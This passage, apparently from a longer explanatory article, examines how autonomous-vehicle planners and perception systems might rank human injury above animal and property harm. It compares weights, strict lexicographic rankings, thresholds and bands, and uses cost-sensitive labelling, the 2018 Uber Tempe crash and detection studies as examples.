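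This reply shows that a car needs a number, but it doesn't show that a survey's average is the right one. It is more defensible to use ethical and legal arguments to decide which differences may count, and surveys only to decide how much they count. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a similar "hybrid" approach that combines ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement. Under rules 7 and 9, a survey could then help set the weight given to a dog, but it could not be used to give an old man a different weight from other people.

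Someone would still have to decide how to combine the answers. Suppose nine people would accept a 0.1 percent risk of seriously injuring a pedestrian to save a dog from certain death, and a tenth person would accept 10 percent. The median is 0.1 percent, but the mean is 1.09 percent. An engineer who used the mean would expose pedestrians to almost eleven times the risk that nine of the ten people would accept.

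## Should the priority be a large weight or a strict ranking?

Any weight sets an exchange rate. If one serious injury counts as much as 90 dead dogs, then a large enough pack of dogs, or a small enough risk of injury, reverses the priority. Rule 7 mentions no exchange rate and, read literally, requires a strict ranking, in which harm to animals and property counts only between options that are equally safe for people. An engineer could try to achieve this with an enormous weight on human injury, or she could drop the weights between ranks and have the planner compare human risk first and everything else afterwards.

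### How large the weight would have to be

Suppose one trajectory has a lower human risk than another by an amount Δ, but does more harm to animals and property, with an extra cost of C. If human risk has a weight of W, the safer trajectory gets the lower total only if:

W · Δ > C, which means W > C / Δ

For the planner always to choose the safer trajectory, W must exceed the largest possible non-human cost divided by the smallest difference in human risk that should count. If the certain death of a dog has a cost of 1, and a one-in-a-million risk of injury should still outweigh it, W must be more than a million. For a one-in-a-billion risk, it must be more than a billion. A strict ranking counts every difference in human risk, however small, so no finite weight is large enough to match it.

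With three ranks, the ratios between the weights multiply. Suppose property damage carries a penalty of 1 per €10,000, so breaking the antique glass, worth €5 million, carries a penalty of 500. If a 1-percentage-point difference in the dog's chance of dying should outweigh the glass, the animal weight must exceed 500 / 0.01 = 50,000. If a one-in-a-million difference in human risk should outweigh the dog's death and the broken glass together, the human weight must exceed 50,500 / 0.000001, or about 50 billion.

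No single score, however it is calculated, can in general reproduce a strict ranking of quantities that vary continuously, as Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) note in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. At every level of human risk, such a score would have to rate the option where the dog dies worse than the option where it lives, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps couldn't overlap, because an option with even slightly higher human risk must score worse than anything at the lower level. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of risk would need a different fraction. But there are more levels of risk between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score can exist.

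### When a finite weight is enough

In a single situation, a finite weight can sometimes reproduce the ranking exactly. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, worked out when this happens for a mathematically convenient class of planning problems (*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, 2026). They tested their results only in simulation.

The answer depends on how the penalty grows with distance. Suppose a car should keep 1.5 metres from a pedestrian, and every metre it goes inside that margin saves 2 units of steering effort. If the penalty is W per metre, any W above 2 keeps the car out of the margin entirely. If the penalty is W times the *square* of the distance, going in by v metres adds a penalty of W·v² and saves 2v, so the total is lowest at v = 1/W. The car goes 10 centimetres inside the margin with a weight of 10 and 1 centimetre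 inside with a weight of 100, but no weight keeps it out completely, because the squared penalty for a small enough distance is always less than the steering effort saved.

With the unsquared penalty, W only has to exceed the rate at which breaking the rule improves the other objectives. Hajieghrary and colleagues found that this rate was often modest. They used recorded driving to calculate suitable weights for three ranks (safety, traffic law and comfort). In nine of the eleven types of scenario where the calculation worked, the three weights were equal or in a ratio of about 2:1:1, compared with 100:10:1 under the usual rule of thumb. In two types of scenario, the comfort weight needed to be at least 89, not the 10 given by the rule of thumb, and a larger top weight would not have fixed that.

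But in all fourteen types of scenario examined, no single set of weights reproduced the strict ranking at every sampled moment. In one episode, sampled every tenth of a second, the typical set had failed by the next sample, and none stayed valid for longer than 0.3 seconds. Checking whether a set is still valid requires solving the strict ranking, so an engineer who wants an exact match saves no work by using weights.

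### Why enormous weights cause trouble

Gerdes and Thornton warn that when some costs are orders of magnitude larger than others, the problem can become "poorly conditioned" and produce rapidly changing inputs or extreme actions. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous penalty dominates the argument however unlikely it is.

With the weight of 50 billion, a change of one in a million in the estimated risk to a pedestrian changes the total cost by 50,000, as much as the certain death of a dog. Real estimates can easily change by more than that between time steps as new sensor data arrives. The car might brake, start to swerve, and brake again, although nothing on the road has changed.

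Rounding is another problem. With this weight, a human risk of 0.001 adds 50 million to the total, which a standard 32-bit number can store only to the nearest 4. A difference of €10,000 in property damage, which counts as 1, can disappear. This is easier to fix, because 64-bit numbers carry about sixteen digits. Hajieghrary and colleagues used weights of up to 100 million, and their solver had no unusual difficulty. However, more precise arithmetic doesn't make the risk estimates steadier, and a strict ranking is even more sensitive to those estimates than a large weight is.

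### Three ordered rules

Gerdes and Thornton's three ordered rules (spare pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then other objects) need no injury estimates. Each rule becomes a soft constraint with a slack variable, a number that measures how far a trajectory breaks the rule, such as how far the car's outline would overlap a pedestrian's. In simplified form, the planner minimises:

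J = path and steering costs + W₁ · s₁ + W₂ · s₂ + W₃ · s₃

The slack variables s₁, s₂ and s₃ correspond to the three rules in order, and all three should stay at zero as long as the car can avoid every collision.

This approach ignores small probabilities. A trajectory either overlaps a pedestrian's predicted position or it doesn't, so a one-in-a-million risk to a pedestrian is never weighed against hitting the dog. But the planner also treats passing a pedestrian at 10 centimetres and at 3 metres as equally good, unless the programmer adds a safety margin. The ranking still depends on weights. If a 1-centimetre overlap with a pedestrian should count for more than a 1-metre overlap with a car, W₁ must be more than a hundred times W₂, which is the ratio C / Δ again.

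Because these rules give animals no rank of their own, the dog comes below even an empty parked car. Ranking the dog above vehicles would make the self-driving car hit an occupied vehicle to spare the dog, and its sensors often can't tell occupied vehicles from empty ones.

The rules also protect the car's occupants only indirectly, by keeping it from hitting vehicles and walls. If the car must hit either a cyclist or a concrete wall, the rules require it to hit the wall, at any speed. The formula does not measure the effect of the impact on the people inside.

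### Solving one rank at a time

Lexicographic model predictive control enforces a strict ranking without weights between the ranks. "Lexicographic" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In model predictive control, the planner optimises the next several seconds of driving afresh at every time step. The lexicographic version solves a sequence of problems each time:

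1. Find the lowest human risk that any available trajectory can achieve.
2. Among the trajectories that achieve it, find the lowest risk to animals.
3. Among those that remain, find the least property damage.
4. Among those that still remain, choose the best one for comfort and progress.

In the three-option dog example, the first problem eliminates every option except braking in lane, so the planner never accounts for the dog.

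Mifsud, Ciocca and Wieber (2021), in *Comfortable and Safe Decelerations for a Self-Driving Transit Bus*, tried this method on a real 19-tonne city bus. In one version, the planner first minimised how far the bus would run into an obstacle, then any braking above a comfort limit of 1.23 metres per second squared, and then the difference from the desired speed. A hard constraint capped braking at 3.7 metres per second squared to protect standing passengers.

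At 40 km/h, the bus needs about ten seconds to stop comfortably. If an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, the bus brakes harder than is comfortable and stops in time. If it appears 20 metres ahead, the bus brakes at the cap and still hits it. The same ranking produces gentle braking, hard braking or a collision at reduced speed, without anyone adjusting a weight between cases.

Mifsud and colleagues declined to say whether the bus should exceed the cap to avoid the collision. The obstacle may be an unimportant object, or a pedestrian who may still get out of the way, whereas up to a hundred passengers can't leave the bus. Programmers using a strict ranking would have to decide this before the bus sets off, and they can't decide it by putting people first, because either choice could injure people.

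In the road tests, which Mifsud and colleagues call very preliminary, the bus followed the planned braking closely, but about 0.2 seconds late and 0.42 metres per second squared too hard. The tests are evidence that a strict ranking can control a heavy vehicle. They are not evidence that it can prioritise a pedestrian over a dog, because the planner did not distinguish between kinds of obstacle.

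A strict ranking takes longer to compute than a weighted sum because it solves several problems per step instead of one. On the bus project's processor, the strict ranking took about 200 milliseconds, compared with 150 for a weighted approximation that Mifsud and colleagues tuned by hand, which braked harder but for a shorter time. Hajieghrary and colleagues consider solving the full sequence too slow for a planner that has to update 10 to 100 times a second. But speed is no longer a strong reason to reject strict rankings, because Arnström and Garofalo (2025), in *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*, report a specialised solver that resolved six levels of conflicting constraints in a real-time driving application.

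### Rulebooks

Real cars have to follow many more than three or four rules, and it isn't always clear which of two rules matters more. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a format for this, developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly an outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, x breaks some higher-ranking rule less badly.

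The rule for harming people, for example, could measure the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies. Under this rule, a car that can't avoid hitting a person slows down as much as possible. The measure covers a sore arm as well as a fatal injury, so it matches rule 7's "personal injury" better than a scale that starts at serious injuries.

A rulebook can leave two rules unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives property safety and animal safety as an example of two rules that may not be comparable. Rule 7 also leaves those two unranked, and only the German commission's commentary adds a priority between them. Censi and colleagues call this kind of addition a priority refinement and prove that it never reverses a strict preference in the original rulebook.

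Censi and colleagues simulated an unavoidable collision, and the car chose a different path depending on whether the rulebook ranked collisions that were its own fault above collisions that others caused. A rulebook can therefore rank liability above harm as easily as people above dogs. The researchers thought national regulations should ideally set the priorities, after public discussion.

Newer work has kept the format and added tests. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, groups rules by priority, has separate categories for vulnerable road users and vehicles, and lets the order of the groups change with the situation. Hajieghrary and colleagues tested a strict ranking of three groups of rules on 16 simulated scenarios. The ranked planner followed the priorities better than an older planner without ranks in 12 of them, the minimum for statistical significance in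 their test.

### Sütfeld's dog

Leon Sütfeld, who led the virtual-reality study of drivers' choices, raised the main objection to a strict ranking. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Should a self-driving car ever run people over on purpose?* (2017), he asked whether always putting human well-being first means a car may never avoid a dog when there is "an ever so little chance of mild injury to a human". He argued that a car has to make reasonable decisions in complex situations, and that categorical rules often fail at this.

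The problem is worse than his question suggests, because almost every manoeuvre slightly changes somebody's risk. Braking raises the risk to the driver behind, and moving half a metre to the left raises it for someone in the next lane. The second rank counts only if two trajectories tie exactly on the first, which calculated risks almost never do. Halder and colleagues give an example with two pairs of costs, each listing the cost for the higher-ranking rule first. A strict ranking prefers (3.005, 100) to (3.006, 2), although the first costs are practically the same and the second are far apart.

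A planner with a strict ranking would therefore behave almost exactly like one that gave animals a weight of zero.

A defender of rule 7 could reply that the rule applies only where damage to an animal *prevents* personal injury. Running over a dog to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of injury prevents an injury once in a million times, so it is a stretch to say it prevents one in this case. This sensible reading answers Sütfeld's example, but a programmer who adopts it has to decide how large a risk must be before avoiding it counts as preventing an injury.

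### Ignoring risks below a threshold

Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks make this decision explicit. Each rule gets a threshold, and the planner counts only the risk above it:

counted risk = max(risk − threshold, 0)

All trajectories at or below the threshold tie at zero, so the lower ranks can decide between them. With a threshold of 1 percent for serious injury, braking in lane (0.1 percent) and hitting the parked car (1 percent) tie, and the self-driving car hits the parked car to spare the dog. If the estimated injury risk from hitting the parked car rises to 1.01 percent, the self-driving car brakes in lane and hits the dog. An increase of one in 10,000 in human risk changes the outcome, even though the tenfold difference between the two options had no effect.

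The threshold creates a more serious problem for risks below it. Suppose the car can either scratch its own paint, with no risk to anyone, or take a 0.9 percent risk of seriously injuring a cyclist. Both risks are below the threshold, so the planner treats them as equal and protects the paint, which is the opposite of what rule 7 requires. Lowering the threshold to one in a million would prevent most such choices, but the risks to people from braking and from hitting the parked car would then both be far above it, and the planner would again ignore the dog.

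Small risks also add up. If cars across a country make ten million manoeuvres a year to spare animals, each with a 0.9-in-a-million risk of injuring someone, every manoeuvre is below a threshold of one in a million. Together they injure about nine people a year. Whether a manoeuvre passes also depends on how finely the planner divides time. A swerve with a total risk of five in a million is over the threshold, but if the planner checks it in twenty steps of equal risk, each step has a risk of only 0.25 in a million and passes.

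This is a problem for any view that ranks human safety strictly above lesser goods but ignores small risks to people. A programmer could respond by limiting the total risk to people on each trip. But the car would then treat two identical dogs differently if it met one at the start of a trip and the other after it had reached the limit.

Wongpiromsarn's example shows how much depends on the threshold and on how risk is measured. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. It can keep going, slow down gently, brake to a stop, or move over a metre. Slowing gently makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. The chance that someone steps into the road is 0.1 percent if the car keeps going and 1 percent if it slows gently.

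If the planner tolerates a 0.1 percent chance of a collision, it keeps going. With a stricter limit, it stops or moves over, depending on how much deviation from the lane it tolerates. If it considers only the worst case and accepts collisions up to a certain speed, it may slow gently. Each of these four options can be best under the same ranking. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no option is best for everyone, and values the format because it lets regulators see the reasons for a choice. This is useful, but a law that specifies only the ranking leaves most of the decision to whoever sets the thresholds. Those thresholds can be simple design choices. For example, *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) tightens selected thresholds in its list of 25 rules by a common factor of 1.25.

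### Grouping risks into bands

Halder and colleagues divide each cost into numbered bands and compare only the band numbers, so large differences in human risk still matter but small ones are treated as ties. Finite weights can then reproduce a strict ranking exactly, because different band numbers differ by at least 1.

Suppose human risk, animal risk and property damage each have bands from 0 to 3. The score is then:

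s = 16 · human band + 4 · animal band + property band

The animal and property terms total at most 4 × 3 + 3 = 15, so they can never outweigh one band of human risk. The weights are powers of two, so a computer can store each rank in its own group of binary digits.

In the dog example, say that human risk up to 0.5 percent is in band 1, risk up to 2 percent is in band 2, and anything higher is in band 3. The second column of scores moves the first boundary from 0.5 to 1.5 percent:

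| Option | Human risk | Animal band | Property band | Score, boundary at 0.5% | Score, boundary at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.1% | 3 | 1 | **29** | 29 |
| Hit the parked car | 1.0% | 0 | 2 | 34 | **18** |
| Steer towards the pedestrian | 2.5% | 0 | 0 | 48 | 48 |

Moving one boundary can change what the car hits. Bands can also rule out a tiny increase in risk while allowing a much larger one. With the boundary at 0.5 percent, the car won't raise the risk from 0.49 to 0.51 percent to save a dog, but it will raise it from 0.51 to 1.99 percent to save a bumper. If an estimate fluctuates around a boundary, the car's choice can change with every time step. The planner can reduce this by switching only when the estimate crosses the boundary by a clear margin, but this delays its response to real danger.

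Halder and colleagues found in 10,000 random test problems that finer bands brought the results closer to those of the strict ranking. In one example with five bands per rule, the planner broke the second rule more than necessary, which allowed it to satisfy the third. They count this as an error because they aim to approximate the strict ranking, but in the dog case this kind of trade-off is the reason to use bands. Finer bands remove the odd jumps at the boundaries, but they also bring back Sütfeld's problem.

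### Allowing a tolerance at each rank

A planner could instead keep every trajectory whose human risk is close to the lowest available and let the lower ranks choose among those. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses a tolerance of this kind because finding the exact optimum at each rank would take too long. The algorithm keeps every option that might be optimal and calculates a guaranteed limit on how far its answer falls short. Under certain assumptions, the gap shrinks to zero as computing time increases. Wongpiromsarn tested the algorithm on a simulated motorway merge, with rules for collisions, braking by the cars behind, following distance and comfort. An engineer who wanted the dog's safety to affect the choice of trajectory would instead set the tolerance deliberately.

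This has no fixed boundary, but it makes choices inconsistent. Take a tolerance of 1 percentage point and three options:

| Option | Risk of serious injury | Dogs killed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 2 |
| B | 0.8% | 1 |
| C | 1.6% | 0 |

B beats A because their risks differ by no more than the tolerance and B kills fewer dogs. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because the difference between their risks exceeds the tolerance. This cycle leaves the planner with no best option. Thresholds and bands avoid such cycles because they assign each trajectory a fixed value before comparing it with others.

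Measuring the tolerance from the lowest available risk also avoids the cycle. A and B are then within 1 point of the minimum, and the car chooses B. But suppose a moment later the car has moved so far towards B that it can no longer reach A. The lowest available risk is now 0.8 percent, which puts C within the tolerance, so the car switches to C and takes a risk it would have rejected at the start. Planners start again many times a second, so this could happen repeatedly in one manoeuvre. A programmer could prevent it by measuring every later choice against the original minimum, but that minimum soon becomes out of date as people move.

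### A cap on top of weights

Ordinary weights don't produce these jumps. A small change in risk can still change which option the car chooses, but only when the two options are almost equally bad, so the choice matters little. The weakness of ordinary weights is that enough animals or expensive property can outweigh a substantial risk to a person.

An engineer can combine the two methods by applying the strict ranking only to human risks above a cap. The planner first minimises any human risk above, say, 0.5 percent. It then compares the remaining trajectories with a cost function in which human risk still has a very large weight. Because human risk below the cap still counts, the car no longer endangers a cyclist to avoid scratching its paint.

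With a weight of 1 on human injury and 0.0001 on an animal's death, the car can still spare a dog when the risk to people is almost the same either way, which answers Sütfeld's objection. The weights alone would justify raising the risk of human injury by 0.9 percentage points to avoid a 90 percent chance of killing a flock of 100 sheep. The cap limits this, because the car cannot choose an option with a human risk above 0.5 percent while it has one below that, however many sheep are in danger.

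This design doesn't comply with the strictest reading of rule 7, because it accepts a tiny risk of human injury to protect an animal. It is easier to defend as the "risk weighing" that the German ordinance requires. It still has a jump at the cap, and small risks still add up across many trips. But with an animal weight this low, the jump affects only large groups of animals, very valuable property, and situations in which every option is already dangerous for people.

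## What if the vehicle mistakes a person for something else?

Every planner described so far, whether it uses weights or a strict ranking, depends on correct labels. Perception software normally gives each object its most probable label, which treats every mistake as equally bad, and the planner can't correct a wrong label.

Suppose the network rates an object in the road as 5 percent likely to be a person, 25 percent likely to be an animal and 70 percent likely to be something harmless. The usual rule is to choose the most likely label, which here is "harmless", so even a planner that puts people first will drive over the object to avoid scratching a parked car.

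### When to act as if a person is there

The alternative is to compare what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the object is a person, M the cost of a miss, and F the cost of a false alarm. If the car acts as if a person is there, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) · F. If it acts as if nobody is there, the expected cost is p · M. The first option is cheaper when:

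(1 − p) · F < p · M, which means p > F / (F + M)

At exactly F / (F + M) the two options cost the same, and a cautious programmer would let the car act as if a person is there. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the same formula for decisions with unequal error costs in general. For the object with a 5 percent chance of being a person, the results are:

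| False-alarm cost : miss cost | Threshold | Expected cost of acting as if a person is there | Expected cost of carrying on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Carry on |
| 1:19 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Tie, so act as if a person is there |
| 1:99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 4.95 | Act as if a person is there |

This calculation ignores the 25 percent chance of an animal. Including it requires a cost for each combination of response and object. With some invented costs:

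| Response | If it is a person (5%) | If it is an animal (25%) | If it is harmless (70%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard, as for a person | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Slow down, as for an animal | M | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05M + 0.35 |
| Carry on | M | 2 | 0 | 0.05M + 0.50 |

If M is 1, the car slows down as it would for an animal, although "harmless" is by far the most probable class. It brakes hard once M is above 12, whereas M would have had to reach 19 if the animal were left out. Giving animals some weight therefore makes this car a little more careful about people too, because it now counts some expected harm from carrying on even when nobody is there.

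This depends on the probabilities being calibrated, meaning that about 5 in 100 objects given a 5 percent chance of being a person are people. Many networks are overconfident. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021), Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues examined recordings from Lyft's self-driving cars. The software gave its most likely class a probability of more than 90 percent on average, yet that class changed for 2.1 percent of road users while the car was tracking them. In one case, the software labelled a pedestrian waiting to cross beside the self-driving car as a car. If a network gives such a pedestrian a 0.1 percent chance of being a person, even a threshold of 1 percent won't protect her.

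### Egoistic and altruistic costs

Chan and colleagues tested how much these costs change what a network recognises. Their network labels every pixel in an image, and they ran it on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from European cities. They wrote two tables of costs by hand, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. In the "altruistic" table, mistaking a person for road costs 1,000 and mistaking road for a person costs 1. If those were the only two classes, the probability threshold for labelling a pixel as a person would be about 0.1 percent. In the "egoistic" table, mistaking a person for road costs only 10, but mistaking a building for road costs 1,000, because hitting a wall endangers the passengers. For comparison, they ran the usual rule, under which all mistakes cost the same.

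Their precision and recall figures for the area of the image where the road usually is can be converted into errors per 1,000 pixels that really show a person:

| Costs | Person pixels missed | Other pixels labelled "person" |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 2 | 1,429 |
| Equal | 50 | 107 |
| Egoistic | 299 | 46 |

In the pavement area, the egoistic costs missed 452 of every 1,000.

The network can miss some of a person's pixels and still detect the person. Under equal costs, most of the missed pixels belonged to people partly hidden behind cars or corners. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked for people the network had missed completely. With the altruistic costs, it missed almost no one but detected many people who weren't there, while with the egoistic costs it seldom detected people who weren't there but missed many real ones.

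The egoistic costs would also give passengers a poor ride. In the road area, only 15 percent of the pixels labelled "building" actually showed one, so the car would repeatedly detect buildings in the road that weren't there.

Removing the last few misses adds many false detections. Moving from equal to altruistic costs recovers 48 missed pixels and adds about 1,320 false ones, or about 27 for each pixel recovered. Chan and colleagues also mention a strict reading of the German rules under which the network may never mistake a person for anything else. That would make the miss cost infinite and the threshold zero. Since these networks give every class at least a tiny probability, the car would detect people everywhere, even on an empty road. A strict ranking therefore can't work in perception, whatever its merits in the planner.

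### Asking the public to set the costs

Somebody still has to choose the numbers, and Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) asked the public in *What Should AI See?* Between June 2019 and November 2020, 520 people gave 5,045 answers in an online survey. Each person was told to imagine being either a passenger in the self-driving car or someone outside it. They saw a street photograph with one object highlighted and rated how bad it would be if the car mistook that object for something else. The scale ran from 1, as bad as confusing a car with a bus, to 1,000,000, for a fatal mistake.

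On average, passengers put the cost of mistaking a person for a drivable surface at about 55,000, and outsiders put it at about 324,000. The difference between women (447,000) and men (40,000) was even larger. In the statistical test, a difference this large between passengers and outsiders occurred by chance only 0.5 percent of the time. That figure is probably too low, because the test shuffled individual answers between the groups, and each person had given about ten.

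The researchers then used each group's average costs in a network and counted the people it overlooked, meaning those for whom it labelled no more than half of their pixels correctly:

| Costs set by | Overlooked within 46.5 metres (braking distance at 50 km/h) | Overlooked within 20.6 metres (braking distance at 30 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 534 (13.5%) | 77 (9.4%) |
| Outsiders | 607 (15.4%) | 82 (10.0%) |
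| Nobody (all mistakes equal) | 745 (18.9%) | 90 (11.0%) |

The car protected people better when it used either group's ratings of how bad each mistake would be than when it followed the usual rule. The outsiders rated overlooking a person as about six times worse than the passengers did, but the car overlooked more people when it used the outsiders' ratings than when it used the passengers'.

This happened because only the ratios between costs matter, and the outsiders also gave higher costs to mistaking other things for people. Suppose one person rates a miss at 100,000 and a false alarm at 10,000, which gives a threshold of about 9 percent. Another rates them at 300,000 and 100,000, which gives a threshold of 25 percent. The second person considers a miss three times as bad as the first does, but the car will fail to recognize more people with the second person's ratings. Chan and colleagues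 think the participants probably didn't foresee this, and suggest that future surveys show people the consequences of their answers.

The average costs of all participants added far fewer false pixels for each missed pixel recovered than the altruistic table did. Compared with equal costs, they recovered about 25 missed pixels per 1,000 and added about 37 false ones, or 1.5 for each pixel recovered. The two studies used different networks and measured different parts of the image, so the comparison with the altruistic table's 27 is rough. Still, it suggests that moderately unequal costs can prevent some misses while adding relatively few false pixels.

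The researchers had many doubts about their own method. Participants found the survey challenging, rating its difficulty at 3.04 out of 5 on average, and some said they understood the questions only after answering several. Those asked to imagine standing outside the car still saw photographs taken from the driver's point of view. The study also covered only cameras, although lidar, radar or cautious planning software might make up for some camera errors.

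Chan and colleagues' ethical doubts are harder to resolve with a better questionnaire. As with surveys about crash dilemmas, people's opinions don't establish what a car ought to do, and a majority's preferences may disadvantage a minority. They also conclude that rule 9 prohibits basing the costs on decisions about which individuals to sacrifice. They see strongly asymmetric costs as one way to implement rule 7, as long as the car remains practical enough for people to use. They neither recommend nor reject using the survey's numbers in real cars.

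Cars have to label every camera image, even if they will almost never have to choose between a dog and a pedestrian. The common objection that crash dilemmas are rare therefore doesn't apply to labeling errors. A manufacturer that doesn't decide how serious each kind of labeling error is has in effect treated them all as equally serious.

### What a wrong label does to the planner

In March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had made of her:

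| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
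| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors had detected her in good time. But each time the software changed its label for her, it ignored her earlier positions in predicting her path, so it never identified that she was walking across the road. When it finally detected the emergency, it waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had introduced because of concerns about false alarms. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

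The car was roughly 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, travelling at about 72 km/h. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, so a correct prediction at that moment would have been enough to prevent the crash. Giving human injury more weight would not have helped, because a planner multiplies that weight by the probability of a collision, and the software had not predicted one. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

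Ivanovic and colleagues built a forecaster that receives the perception software's probabilities for all the classes instead of the usual single label. They tested it on recordings from Tokyo in which the software was often uncertain. Over three seconds, the forecaster's average error was 0.65 metres, compared with 0.69 metres when it received a single label. The gain was small, but in one example, involving a vehicle that the software could hardly classify, the average error fell by 1.9 metres.

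Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, connected this forecaster to a planner and tested it in simulated driving. When planning eight seconds ahead, the planner scored 0.79 out of 1 for overall driving quality, compared with 0.55 when it used an older forecaster that takes no class probabilities. The simulated scenarios contained no class probabilities, so this result is not strong evidence for passing them on. Shah and colleagues attribute the improvement to better-calibrated forecasts. The older forecaster was also easy to beat, since a crude one that assumed everyone would keep moving at the same speed scored 0.72.

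A stronger reason to pass the probabilities on is that cautious labels can put real people in danger. Suppose an object ahead has a 5 percent chance of being a person, and the car can avoid hitting it only by steering towards the pavement, where it has a 10 percent chance of hitting a pedestrian. With a threshold of 1 percent, the perception system labels the object "person". A planner that receives only this label compares a certain collision with a person to a 10 percent chance of one, and steers towards the pedestrian. If it received the probabilities, it would compare 5 percent with 10 percent and keep the car in its lane.

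A low threshold for classifying an object as a person works well when the car only has to decide whether to brake. When the car has to choose between two possible victims, the perception system should report a 5 percent chance that an object is a person as 5 percent, and the planner's weights should account for the greater harm of hitting a person. Otherwise the car applies the extra caution twice to the doubtful object and only once to the pedestrian.

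Neither approach helps if perception doesn't report the object at all. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that UniAD, a learned driving system, passes on only the objects it is tracking. Later stages don't receive the shape or position of anything else, so a planner can't apply a weight to it.

### How well cars detect people and animals now

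Detection software still misses important objects in published tests. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) examined moments when a car needed to brake and measured how often the software detected the object that mattered most. On three collections of driving data, a first pass over the images found that object 84.8, 90.2 and 70.4 percent of the time. The paper's method then adds imaginary objects to the planner to find where a missed object would change the car's path, and checks those places again. This raised the figures to 92.3, 96.5 and 96.3 percent. The second check worked less well for pedestrians and cyclists, recovering only 24 to 45 percent of those the first pass had missed.

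A car gets many images of the same person, which should help, but its misses aren't independent, because whatever hides her in one image usually hides her in the next. If they were independent, a car that missed her in 15 percent of images would miss her five times in a row less than once in 10,000 attempts. Wrong labels also persist. When Ivanovic and colleagues replaced each label in the Lyft data with the most common one over half a second, this corrected only 1 to 3 percent of the cases where the label had switched.

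Results also depend heavily on the sensors. *WorkIng* (2026) tested three detectors in motorway work zones by day, using a score that reflects both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. For pedestrians, a lidar detector scored 0.71, one that combines lidar with cameras scored 0.64, and one that uses only cameras scored 0.12. For cars, the scores were 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60. All three detected pedestrians, the class that rule 7 puts first, less well than cars. The detectors are several years old, and robotaxi companies may not use anything like them.

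Darkness makes cameras more likely to miss people, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. In a manual check of 300 images for *MobileOcc* (2025), a dataset for small mobile robots, the software missed more people at night but was still usually right when it reported one. If cars behave similarly, it would be sensible to lower the confidence required to report a person after dark, because there are few false alarms. This would help only when the network gives at least some probability that a person is there.

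Researchers have less driving data from the night than from the day. According to *WTEFNet* (2025), only about 20 percent of the clips in BDD100K and 17 percent of the scenes in nuScenes, two standard datasets, show driving at night. Takken and You (2026), in *NightSteps*, say little is known about how well software predicts at night whether a pedestrian will cross. They collected dashcam footage from six cities to test this. Human viewers predicted correctly 88 percent of the time, which suggests the task is hard even with good eyesight.

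Thermal cameras are a promising addition because they register body heat and need no light. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, published 4,000 pairs of ordinary and infrared road images, and a detector trained on the infrared images worked well on pedestrians in other datasets. Thermal imaging also suits other warm-blooded animals, and *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles* (2025) applies it to deer. But heat alone doesn't distinguish a large dog from a crawling child, so the car would still need to recognise the shape.

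Animals are largely absent from the standard tests. The ten categories in the nuScenes detection test include traffic cones but no animals, and neither of the studies by Chan and colleagues had a category for them. A detector can therefore get an excellent score without having to tell a dog from a bin. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes scoring misses according to how vulnerable the overlooked road user is and how fast the car would hit them. The metric sorts road users into two groups, vulnerable people and vehicles with crumple zones. To test the German commission's full ranking, it would need a third group for animals and a penalty for mistaking a person for an animal.

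## How cautious can the vehicle be before it stops being practical?

Giving human injury a very high weight can make a car impractical in three ways. The car may brake for people who are not there, drive too slowly to be useful, or stop because it finds no acceptable path. These failures waste passengers' time. Some also injure people, which is a more serious objection to a design meant to put people first.

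### Braking for people who are not there

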